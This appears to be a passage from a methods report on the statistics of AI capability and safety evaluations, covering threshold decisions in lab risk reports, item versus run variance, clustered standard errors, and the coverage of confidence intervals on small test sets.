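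Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That range is too wide to show whether the speedup exceeds a simple threshold of 2, but better data could. If the estimate is relative to research without AI, however, even a precise figure of 3 would not settle whether Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold under the July wording.

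Writing a threshold into a voluntary policy does not prevent any of this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its commitments.

### Whether the reports support their conclusions

Stein-Perlman reviewed the safety evaluations that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2025 and found that the companies mostly did not explain why their results indicated safety or what results would have changed their conclusions. For instance, OpenAI judged that its o3 model could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, though it was close. But o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and OpenAI did not explain how it reached its conclusion from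 those scores.

Anthropic's 2025 reports contained numeric thresholds, which weakens the idea that thresholds alone prevent reasoning after the fact. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one biology benchmark was too saturated to rule anything out. In the next report, on Claude 4, it said that its models were below the threshold on that benchmark and did not mention the earlier verdict. A threshold constrains an evaluator only if a decision follows from crossing it.

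Company practice has improved since then, but unevenly. OpenAI compared several of GPT-6 Astra's scores with stated thresholds, including the 80% on laboratory questions discussed earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims and lists the argument's limitations. An earlier Anthropic report on Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change its assessment, the kind of statement Stein-Perlman had found missing.

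The old complaint still applies to biology. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the threshold for new biological weapons, but asked what higher number would have meant that it had. Without an answer, readers can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

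METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the part on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Surveying more people would reduce only the first of these problems. If staff tend to misjudge how much the model helps them, a larger survey would measure their average answer more precisely, but that average would still be wrong.

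Outsiders can also struggle to check an overall judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including the full survey and Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the AI research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. So if Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be below the threshold, it may not have to get the outside review that would be most likely to catch the mistake.

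### Using a threshold to trigger a closer look

A developer can fix a numeric threshold in advance without basing the final verdict on it alone. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" as early warnings. The Future of Life Institute reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, although Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level itself. Anthropic similarly turned its threshold for autonomous capabilities into a "checkpoint" in 2024. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically apply them.

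In the biology example, a 0.99 probability that accuracy exceeds 80% is a good reason to start a trial with novices, but not enough to conclude that the model is dangerous. The evaluator can set the error rate of this trigger with the methods in earlier sections, and outsiders can check whether the trial took place.

The second stage is the weak point, because an evaluator who is free to interpret the trial afterwards has only postponed the problem. Before the trial starts, the evaluator can write down which results would lead to stricter safeguards, which would not, and what happens if the results are ambiguous. Anthropic's experience with laboratory studies suggests that ambiguous results are common. One possible default, based on its decision on Opus 4, is to apply the stricter safeguards until the evidence rules out the need for them.

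## Whether the claim is about these questions or a wider population

An evaluator who compares a score with a threshold has to decide whether to include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Two evaluators can use the same answers, threshold and method and still report very different probabilities if one makes a claim about the questions on the test and the other about a wider population of similar questions.

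*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) defines both targets. If $x_i$ is the chance that the model answers item i correctly on any one run, *benchmark accuracy* is the average of $x_i$ over the fixed set of n items in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is the average over all potential items similar to those.

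The difference is clearest for a deterministic model, like the earlier one that gets the same 85 of 100 questions right on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 85%, so the probability that it exceeds 80% is 1. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because a different 100 questions might have included more of the kind it gets wrong. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that its generalized accuracy exceeds 80% remains 0.88.

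Some claims are about a finite set of questions larger than the one tested. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a bank of 200 and the claim is about the whole bank, correcting for sampling without replacement cuts the standard error from 3.6 points to 2.5.

Some current models are close to deterministic. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, five times each. It solved 42 tasks every time, two in four of the five runs and six in none, for an average of 87.2%. As long as it keeps solving those 42, its score on these 50 tasks can't fall below 84%, so its accuracy on them is almost certainly above 80%. For a claim about similar tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points, assuming the 50 are a random sample of such tasks. The average is 7.2 points above 80%, or only 1.55 standard errors, too little to pass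 a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Full determinism is hard to achieve. A model's *temperature* controls how random its word choices are, and testers sometimes set it to zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks and found that scores still varied at temperature zero. One agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They attribute the variation to details such as rounding and how servers batch requests.

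### Item variance and run variance

For a model that is not deterministic, $x_i$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose an evaluator draws one item at random and runs the model on it once. The variance of the result has two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(x)}_{\sigma_B^2}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}[x(1-x)]}_{\sigma_W^2}$$

The first part is the *item variance* and the second is the *run variance*, both of which appear in the bootstrap formula. The equation holds for any mix of easy and hard items because Var(x) is E[x²] − p² and E[x(1 − x)] is p − E[x²], so the E[x²] terms cancel when added. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

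For generalized accuracy, the variance of the average score over n items with K runs each is (σ_B² + σ_W²/K)/n, as before. For benchmark accuracy, item variance drops out, leaving σ_W²/(nK). The table gives the resulting standard errors, in percentage points, for three hypothetical models that average 85% on 100 items.

| Model | Benchmark, 1 run | Benchmark, 5 runs | Generalized, 1 run | Generalized, 5 runs |
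|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets the same items right | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Item and run variance are equal | 2.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Has an 85% chance on every item | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

After one run, all three models have the same standard error for generalized accuracy, which is the ordinary binomial standard error. The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy matters most for the consistent model. After five runs, the model in the middle row is five points above an 80% threshold, which is 4.4 standard errors for benchmark accuracy but 1.8 for generalized accuracy. Under the normal approximation, the probability of exceeding the threshold is above 0.999 for benchmark accuracy and about 0.96 for generalized accuracy.

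Wang argues that run variance alone is enough only when the specific questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with public questions. On most tests, people want to know about an underlying ability, so Wang criticises the confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line agents, for leaving out item variance. OpenAI's default bootstrap also leaves it out.

Separating item variance from run variance requires at least two runs per item. To estimate the run variance, σ_W², from K runs, the analyst calculates the variance of the answers to each item, dividing by K − 1, and averages these variances over items. Subtracting σ_W²/K from the variance of the item averages then gives the item variance. A cruder estimate of run variance uses only the differences among the K overall scores. Wang simulated 100 coin-flip questions with five runs each and found that the variance of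 this cruder estimate was about 500 times that of the per-item estimate.

### NIST's comparison of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's summary of the report compares three ways of calculating 95% intervals on GPQA-Diamond.

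The simplest standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. For benchmark accuracy, it made the intervals much too wide, as the formulas above predict, because the calculation includes item variance. For generalized accuracy, the same intervals were valid, though running each item more times made them narrower. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Likewise, a model can be clearly above a threshold on the benchmark without being clearly above it on the wider population of questions.

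The narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy came from a *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, it assumes that

$$\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}=\mu+b_i$$

where μ reflects the AI model's ability and $b_i$ how easy item i is. The analyst assumes that the values of $b_i$ come from a normal distribution, estimates its spread from the data, and averages $x$ over that distribution to get generalized accuracy. The extra precision depends on these assumptions. NIST reports the advantage for mixed models that are well specified, and notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data.

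Mixed models also estimate the variance between questions separately from the variance between runs. The AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether logical statements are valid. On the table task, their answers to each question were more consistent across runs, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore improve an estimate of generalized accuracy more on the logic task.

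### Why repeated answers are not new items

In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, repeated runs can remove at most two thirds of the variance. That limit follows from the split into item and run variance:

$$\sigma_B^2=\int_0^1\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2dx=\tfrac1{12},\qquad \sigma_W^2=\int_0^1x(1-x)\,dx=\tfrac16$$

With K runs per item, the variance of an item's average score is

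$$\frac1{12}+\frac1{6K}=\frac14\times\frac{1+2/K}{3}$$

The 1/4 is the variance with one run per item. Using K runs per item multiplies it by (1 + 2/K)/3, where only the 2/K term comes from variance between runs. Ten runs per item therefore leave 40% of the single-run variance.

An evaluator who runs 100 such items ten times each has 1,000 answers. Treating them as 1,000 independent items gives a standard error of 1.6 points, but the correct figure for generalized accuracy is 3.2. Answers to the same item are correlated, because an item that is hard on one run is usually hard on the next. The correlation is ρ = σ_B²/(σ_B² + σ_W²), which is 1/3 here. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual correction, called the *design effect*:

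$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where m is the average number of related answers in a group. With ten answers per item, the design effect is 1 + 9/3 = 4, so the 1,000 answers are worth 250 independent items. Even with unlimited runs, 100 items would be worth no more than 300.

This mistake would change the verdict in the OSWorld example. Treating GPT-6 Astra's 250 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 points, so its lead over 80% is 3.4 standard errors and it passes easily. The correct lead for new tasks is 1.55 standard errors, because the 250 attempts provide only slightly more information than 50 independent tasks would. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, avoids the mistake by resampling whole questions, as Indeed does.

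Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove run variance. Suppose the items are true-or-false questions, and at temperature zero the model always gives the answer it used to give more often. In the example above, every $x_i$ above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. Run variance disappears, but item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for a single run stays the same.

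Setting the temperature to zero can change accuracy too. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average is 67%. At temperature zero it becomes 75%, which would put the model above a 70% threshold. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent's average fell from 31.4% at the recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero. A test at temperature zero is therefore useful mainly for a model that people will use at that temperature.

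### Inference about a fixed set of prompts

Kher and colleagues (2025) estimate benchmark accuracy, treating the prompts as fixed. They combine the beta posteriors for the individual prompts into whatever summary the evaluator needs, such as the average success rate, the success rate on the worst prompt, or the number of prompts on which the model succeeds more than 90% of the time.

One run on the 27 GAIA questions scored 63%, but the posterior for the average success rate centred on 54%. With so few questions, a single run could easily be that far off by chance. The earlier finding that only six questions had a success rate above 90% is about reliability on individual questions, which the average doesn't measure. An agent that succeeds 54% of the time on every question would typically get 14 or 15 right in a run without being reliable on any of them. Single runs were also a poor guide to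 which tasks were hard. On 15 simulated household tasks, an agent failed four in one run, but it solved two of those four in at least ten of 15 further attempts each.

After each result, the method also picks the next prompt to run, choosing the one that should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts are above the threshold. On GAIA and the household tasks, this took 43–44% fewer runs than spreading runs evenly across prompts. It gave no clear advantage on a set of 100 harmful requests with a threshold of 95%, because the model refused nearly all of them reliably.

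Enough runs can make such a posterior as narrow as the evaluator likes, but it still describes only those prompts. If the evaluator knew the agent's exact success rate on each of the 27 GAIA questions, and these rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error for generalized accuracy would still be 5.6 points. Kher and colleagues list the fixed set of prompts as a limitation and suggest that future work also model the variation from sampling prompts.

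### Related items and clustered standard errors

Different questions can be correlated in the same way as repeated answers to one question. If a model misunderstands a passage of text, it may get every question about that passage wrong. A *clustered standard error* allows for this by adding up the errors within each group before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

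Here $s_i$ is the score on item i, $\bar s$ is the average score, and c runs over the groups. Deviations from the average tend to cancel within a group if its items are unrelated, but they add up and increase the standard error if the model tends to get the items in a group all right or all wrong.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns of the table give the probability, using the normal approximation and a flat prior, that generalized accuracy exceeds a threshold one point below the score.

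| Test | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Probability, simple | Probability, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

On DROP, clustering the standard error lowers the probability from near certainty to about three in four. The 9,622 questions give only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, so a model must score 2.2 points above the threshold, instead of 0.7, to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Ignoring clustering also makes an evaluator overconfident that a low-scoring model is below the threshold, which matters when trying to rule out a dangerous capability. If the DROP score were one point below the threshold, the simple standard error would give a probability of 0.01 that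 the model is above it, but the clustered one would give 0.23.

The correction matters even more when software generates many questions from a few sources. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, has 6,690 questions based on 120 rules. Claude Opus 4.6 got 77.8% right, with a published margin of one point either way that treats the questions as independent. If the model always got either all or none of a rule's questions right, the test would be equivalent to 120 independent questions, and the margin would be 7.4 points. For a claim about new rules, the right margin is probably between the two, so it's unclear whether the score is strong evidence that accuracy exceeds, say, 75%.

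Some tests have both repeated runs and related items. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures how often AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests adapted from 60 originals and runs each request ten times. The paper averages the ten runs of each request, then groups the 600 averages by original request. It gives both simple and clustered intervals, so readers can see how much the grouping changes them.

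A mixed model can also account for groups, but it typically assumes that every pair of items in a group is equally correlated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that this assumption fails if some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't. Miller's formula doesn't need the assumption, so a large gap between the two methods' results suggests that it may not hold.

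Whether to cluster standard errors depends on the claim. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the data alone can't determine this. The adjustment is justified if the population contains groups that are missing from the sample. In one simulation, they sampled at random from a population of 100 groups, all of which appeared in the data. The ordinary standard error for a treatment effect was correct, and the clustered one was 25 times as large.

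By this reasoning, a claim about new passages needs clustering by passage, but a claim about only the passages in DROP does not. MGSM samples only ten languages, and clustering by problem covers new problems in those languages but not new languages.

*Resolution Diagnostics* corrected for clustering by grouping questions into 14 categories, which raised the number of unresolved comparisons between models from four out of nine to six. For one pair, the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621. The corrected figures are relevant if the claim extends to new categories. If it covers only those 14, and the questions are a random sample within each, the correction overstates the uncertainty.

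### What random sampling would settle

The standard error for generalized accuracy assumes that the items, or groups of items, were drawn at random from the population, which is not true of most tests. Miller's population is hypothetical, and for a hand-written test it amounts to the other questions the same people might have written.

An evaluator can do better when the whole population is on a list, such as every request that customers sent to a company last month. If the evaluator draws 500 of them at random, the model's observed accuracy is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, and the usual standard error is valid. The sample will also have roughly the same mix of topics as the list, which matters because difficulty varies by topic. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for its 22 models, so a model's accuracy on "science questions"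 depends on what share of them are about chemistry.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three requirements for drawing conclusions about real use from a safety test. The test must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from noise, its inputs must represent those in real use, and a good result must reflect an underlying property of the model, not just that it has learned to pass the test. A large random sample of last month's requests meets the first requirement, but it meets the second only while customers keep making the same kinds of requests. It does not show why the model succeeds, so it does not establish the third.

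*DiagnosticIQ* illustrates this last gap with an experiment that reversed the comparisons in each maintenance rule, so that "above" became "below", and added "None of the above" as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer 63% of the time and the correct one only 21% of the time. Testing it on thousands more ordinary questions, even from new rules, would have made its original score more precise without revealing this weakness.

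Random sampling also doesn't remove grading errors. An AI model that marks the answers may be too generous to some models and too harsh on others. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding judges reduces this part of the error, but adding more questions does not.

Random sampling doesn't correct for leaked questions either, since a model's score on a random sample from a leaked bank still overstates its accuracy on new questions. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks from inflating scores, but a claim about a wider population still depends on how the data providers chose the questions.

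## Which methods hold up on small test sets

The methods described so far disagree most on short tests, which remain common because good questions are expensive. Expert labels for the 510 contracts in CUAD, a legal benchmark, cost about $2 million by one estimate. The AIME mathematics competition, a popular test for language models, has 15 problems. To check whether a method works on tests this small, a researcher can simulate models with known accuracies, generate many test results, and count how often the method's interval contains the true accuracy.

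### Coverage on independent items

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (N = 3, 10, 30 and 100), 80,000 in total. They calculated five intervals for every test: Wald, percentile bootstrap (with 10,000 resamples), Wilson, Clopper-Pearson, and the credible interval from a uniform prior. They used 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and compared each level with the actual coverage. Five repetitions with new random numbers gave almost identical results.

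On short tests, the Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than they should have. Even with 100 items, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was close to the stated level for the Wilson and credible intervals at all four test sizes, and above it for Clopper-Pearson. Bowyer and colleagues found similar problems with the Wald and bootstrap methods when they compared two models.

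The Wald interval's average coverage, calculated from the binomial formula, is about 50% with 3 test items, 77% with 10 and 87% with 30. Much of the shortfall comes from perfect scores and zeros, which produce an interval of zero width. If true accuracies are uniformly distributed, every score from 0 to N is equally likely, so the proportion of tests with one of these two scores is 2/(N + 1), which is half with 3 items but only 2% with 100.

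Real results show the same failures. In a 20-question tool-use test from the software company LangChain, a model must spell out strings of letters using 26 tools that each type one letter. When Bowyer and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for several models on this test, some Wald intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. On 20 questions, 19 right answers give a Wald interval from 85% to 105%, and 20 right answers give one from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval for a perfect score runs from 84% to 100%. An analyst can cut off an interval at 100%, but a zero-width interval is a more serious problem because it implies that 20 questions are enough to determine the model's accuracy exactly.

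### The advantage of a matching prior

The main simulation draws true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior, so the credible interval is guaranteed to have the right coverage on average. Among simulated models with any given score, 95% have a true accuracy inside the interval. The credible interval's success is therefore weak evidence that it would work if true accuracies were distributed differently. The Wilson interval doesn't use a prior, so its success is stronger evidence.

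Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing true accuracies from three other distributions, centred on 50%, 83% and 17%, while keeping the uniform prior for the analysis. The credible intervals were too wide, so they contained the true accuracy more often than stated, but this effect shrank fairly quickly as N grew. The researchers also fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%, simulated 3,000 tests for each, and got much the same results.

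These checks support a broad prior, but they don't test a confident prior that is wrong. In the earlier example, the prior counts an old model's score of 75% as 100 items. If the new model's true accuracy is 85%, the 95% credible interval from a new 100-item test will contain that value less than half the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend uniform priors partly to avoid this danger.

### What average coverage can hide

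Averaging coverage over all accuracies from 0 to 1 gives equal weight to models at 50% and at 95%, although most methods perform much worse at 95%. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) measured coverage at fixed accuracies instead. With a true accuracy of 95% and 20 items, the 95% Wald and bootstrap intervals covered the truth about 66% of the time. With 10 items, coverage fell to about 40%, because a model with 95% accuracy gets all ten right about 60% of the time, and both intervals then shrink to the single point 100%.

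Anglin also tested a simple repair for the bootstrap, adding one artificial right answer and one artificial wrong answer before resampling. For a score of 20 out of 20, the interval then runs from 86% to 100% instead of having no width. The repaired interval's coverage was acceptable at every accuracy and test-set size in the study, down to 10 items.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports the worst case as well as the average. Arawjo simulated tests with 12 true accuracies between 2% and 98%, seven of them within 10 points of either end, and also drew small samples from the results of large real benchmarks, treating the model's score on the whole benchmark as its true accuracy. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals.

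| Interval | Simulated data, average | Simulated data, worst case | Real data, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Credible, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Credible, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

The uniform prior's average coverage is very close to the nominal level, but its worst case is 81%. On a ten-item test, a model with 98% accuracy gets at least one item wrong about 18% of the time, and even one error lowers the upper end of the credible interval to 97.7%, so the interval misses the true accuracy. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) found that Bayesian intervals had the best average coverage but zero coverage for some combinations of test size and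 true rate, which did not happen with Wilson intervals. Coverage is zero for a model that is always right, for example, because a credible interval with equal tails always ends slightly below 100%.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The real data support this for very short tests, since the bootstrap's coverage was only 85.5% with 15 items. But with 100 items its coverage was 95.3%, and Wald's was 94.9%. Coverage was lower in the simulated data, at about 91% for both methods with 100 items, because so many of the simulated accuracies were close to 0 or 100%. Near 100 items, the warning therefore matters more for models with accuracies close to those extremes.

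### Errors in the direction that matters

An interval can lead to a false claim that accuracy exceeds a threshold when its lower end is above the true accuracy. Ordinary coverage combines this error with the opposite one, where the whole interval lies below the true accuracy. The next table uses the binomial formula to show the rate of each error separately for 95% intervals on 100 items. Ideally, each would occur 2.5% of the time.

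| Interval | True accuracy 80%: interval too high | True accuracy 80%: interval too low | True accuracy 95%: interval too high | True accuracy 95%: interval too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 4.7% | 2.0% | 11.8% | 0.4% |
| Wilson | 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Credible, uniform prior | 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

At a true accuracy of 80%, the Wald interval's total coverage is 93.3%, close to the nominal 95%. But if an evaluator passes every model whose interval lies above 80%, a model exactly on the threshold passes 4.7% of the time, almost twice the intended 2.5%. When the threshold and the true accuracy are both 95%, the model passes nearly one time in eight. Anglin found that when accuracy is high, bootstrap intervals that miss the true accuracy also tend to lie above it.

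The Wilson interval is safer here, but only because the accuracies are high. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) plots the one-sided coverage of upper bounds on 20 items. Wilson's upper bound mostly covered more often than stated when the true rate was low, and less often when it was high. The pattern is reversed for its lower bound, because swapping right and wrong answers turns one bound into the other. Wilson is therefore riskier for a safety evaluator who wants to show that a model succeeds on more than 5% of dangerous tasks. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval on 20 tasks will be above 5% in 7.5% of samples, instead of the intended 2.5%. Clopper-Pearson keeps this error at or below 2.5% at every true rate, but its one-sided coverage in the same study was commonly above 98.5% when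 the target was 97.5%.

Coverage jumps up and down as the true rate changes, because the score has to be a whole number. Garthwaite and colleagues would allow coverage to fall below the stated level at some true rates, provided that its average between each jump and the next does not. Clopper-Pearson meets this standard, but Wilson does not. Garthwaite and colleagues designed their own method to meet it with the shortest possible intervals on average. Its intervals are narrower than Clopper-Pearson's, but it does not guarantee at least the stated coverage at every true rate, as Clopper-Pearson does.

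### Coverage on grouped items

For items that come in groups, such as questions about the same passage, Bowyer and colleagues ran a second simulation. They drew an overall accuracy, then a separate accuracy for each group scattered around it, then the answers. In symbols, with θ for the overall accuracy and θ_t for the accuracy on group t,

$$d\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(1,1),\qquad \theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,1),\qquad \theta_t\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\big)$$

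A small d makes the groups very different from each other. The correlation between two answers in the same group is 1/(1 + d), which has a median of 0.59 in this set-up. That is strong but plausible, since Miller's two standard errors for DROP imply a correlation of roughly 0.54, though the figure for RACE-H is only about 0.1.

Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every test-set size. The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and simple credible intervals failed because they ignore grouping. Clustered standard errors account for grouping but also fell short on small test sets. The Bayesian method again had an advantage because it used the same distributions as the simulation. It still did well when Bowyer and colleagues varied the distribution of overall accuracy, but they didn't vary the distribution of d, so the method remains untested under a wrong assumption about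 the strength of grouping.

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for small tests with grouped items. Anglin has since tested one, which adjusts the number of items before applying an ordinary formula. Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 items right, the items come in 20 groups of five, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.5.

1. Divide the number of items by the design effect, which is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. This leaves about 33.
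2. Allow for the small number of groups by multiplying by (1.96/2.09)², where 2.09 replaces 1.96 as the 95% multiplier for 20 groups. This leaves about 29.
3. Calculate the Wilson interval for a score of 85% on 29 items.

The result is 68% to 94%, compared with 77% to 91% if the analyst ignores the groups.

Anglin simulated a model that classifies texts with 90% accuracy, with about 30 texts from each author and a correlation of about 0.1. The Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers and then applies the Wald formula, contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time when it ignored authorship. With the adjustment above, coverage rose to 94.7% with 20 authors. Resampling whole authors gave 91.7% coverage, even with an artificial author added to prevent zero-width intervals. Resampling both authors and their texts gave 94.7%, because this two-level bootstrap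 counts some variation twice, and the extra width made up for the small number of authors. With only about three texts per author, it made the intervals wider than necessary.

The choice of what to resample can matter more than the choice of formula. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of agents that operate computers, using success rates based on real evaluations. For the score on a whole suite of tasks, intervals from a bootstrap that resampled only the repeated runs contained the true value 17% of the time. Also resampling the configurations of the computer environment raised coverage to 56%, and adding the task scenarios raised it to 95%. In an experiment on how language models play strategic games, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) found that resampling whole groups of related trials gave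 intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. One would expect that much widening with a seventeenth as many independent trials, and switching between the Wald and Wilson formulas could not correct an error that large.

### How large is large enough

Miller considers the normal approximation sufficient for any test with many questions, provided that the standard error accounts for any grouping of questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of questions, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, do no worse on large tests and do much better on small ones. Their slowest Bayesian calculation took 0.2 seconds. They also argue that an evaluator can't easily tell in advance whether a test is large enough, and deliberately avoid naming an exact cut-off.

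By the binomial formula, a 95% Wald interval from 100 test items covers the true accuracy 94% of the time if that accuracy is 50%, but only 88% of the time if it is 95%. A common textbook rule permits the normal approximation when one expects at least five right and five wrong answers. A model with 95% accuracy just meets this rule, with five expected errors. Brown and colleagues warned in 2001 that such rules were misleading, and recommended Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for small samples.

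On a test with thousands of questions, such as DROP, all these intervals are nearly identical for an ordinary score, and Miller's correction for grouping matters far more than the choice of interval. On a test of 20 or 100 questions, there is little reason to prefer Wald, since Wilson takes one line of code.

### The same score on three test sizes

The methods give different answers about whether accuracy exceeds 80%, even on the same data. The table compares them for a score of 85% on 20, 100 and 500 independent items.

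| Method | What the number means | 17 of 20 | 85 of 100 | 425 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Share of a normal curve centred on the score that lies above 80% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| Bootstrap, counting ties | Chance that a model with 85% accuracy scores at least 80% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| Posterior, uniform prior | Probability that true accuracy exceeds 80%, given the score and the prior | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
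| 1 minus exact p-value | Chance that a model with 80% accuracy scores below 85% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.998 |

With 20 items, the methods give probabilities from 0.59 to 0.83. Much of the gap comes from bootstrap resamples that score exactly 80%, and without these ties the bootstrap figure falls to 0.65. Even the highest figure is weak support for the claim, and the exact 95% lower bound on accuracy is 65.6%.

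With 100 items, the range shrinks to six points, which can still change a decision. The earlier rule approves a model only if its posterior probability is above 0.9. Someone who mistook the normal approximation or the bootstrap share for that probability would approve a model that the rule rejects.

With 500 items, the choice of method no longer matters for this score. All four figures are at least 0.998, and the lower bound is 82.1%. The methods agree partly because the score is five points above the threshold, which is about three standard errors on 500 items. With a smaller margin, as in the earlier case of 820 right answers out of 1,000, the normal approximation and the exact test can still lead to different conclusions, even though the test is longer.

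## Showing that a capability is absent or a failure is rare

A regulator worried about a dangerous model wants evidence that its success rate is *below* a threshold, or that it almost never fails in some harmful way, whereas a buyer who wants a competent model hopes for a high score. The binomial formulas still apply with the direction reversed. But a low score can come from a weak test as well as from a weak model, and an affordable test may never show a very rare failure.

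### Who has to prove what

As in the earlier tests, someone who claims competence starts by assuming p ≤ t, and succeeds if the lower confidence bound is above t. Someone who claims safety should start from the opposite assumption, p ≥ t, and succeeds if the upper confidence bound is below t. For x successes in n attempts, the p-value for a claim of safety is the chance of a score this low or lower from a model exactly at the threshold:

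$$p\text{-value}=\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}t^{k}(1-t)^{n-k}$$

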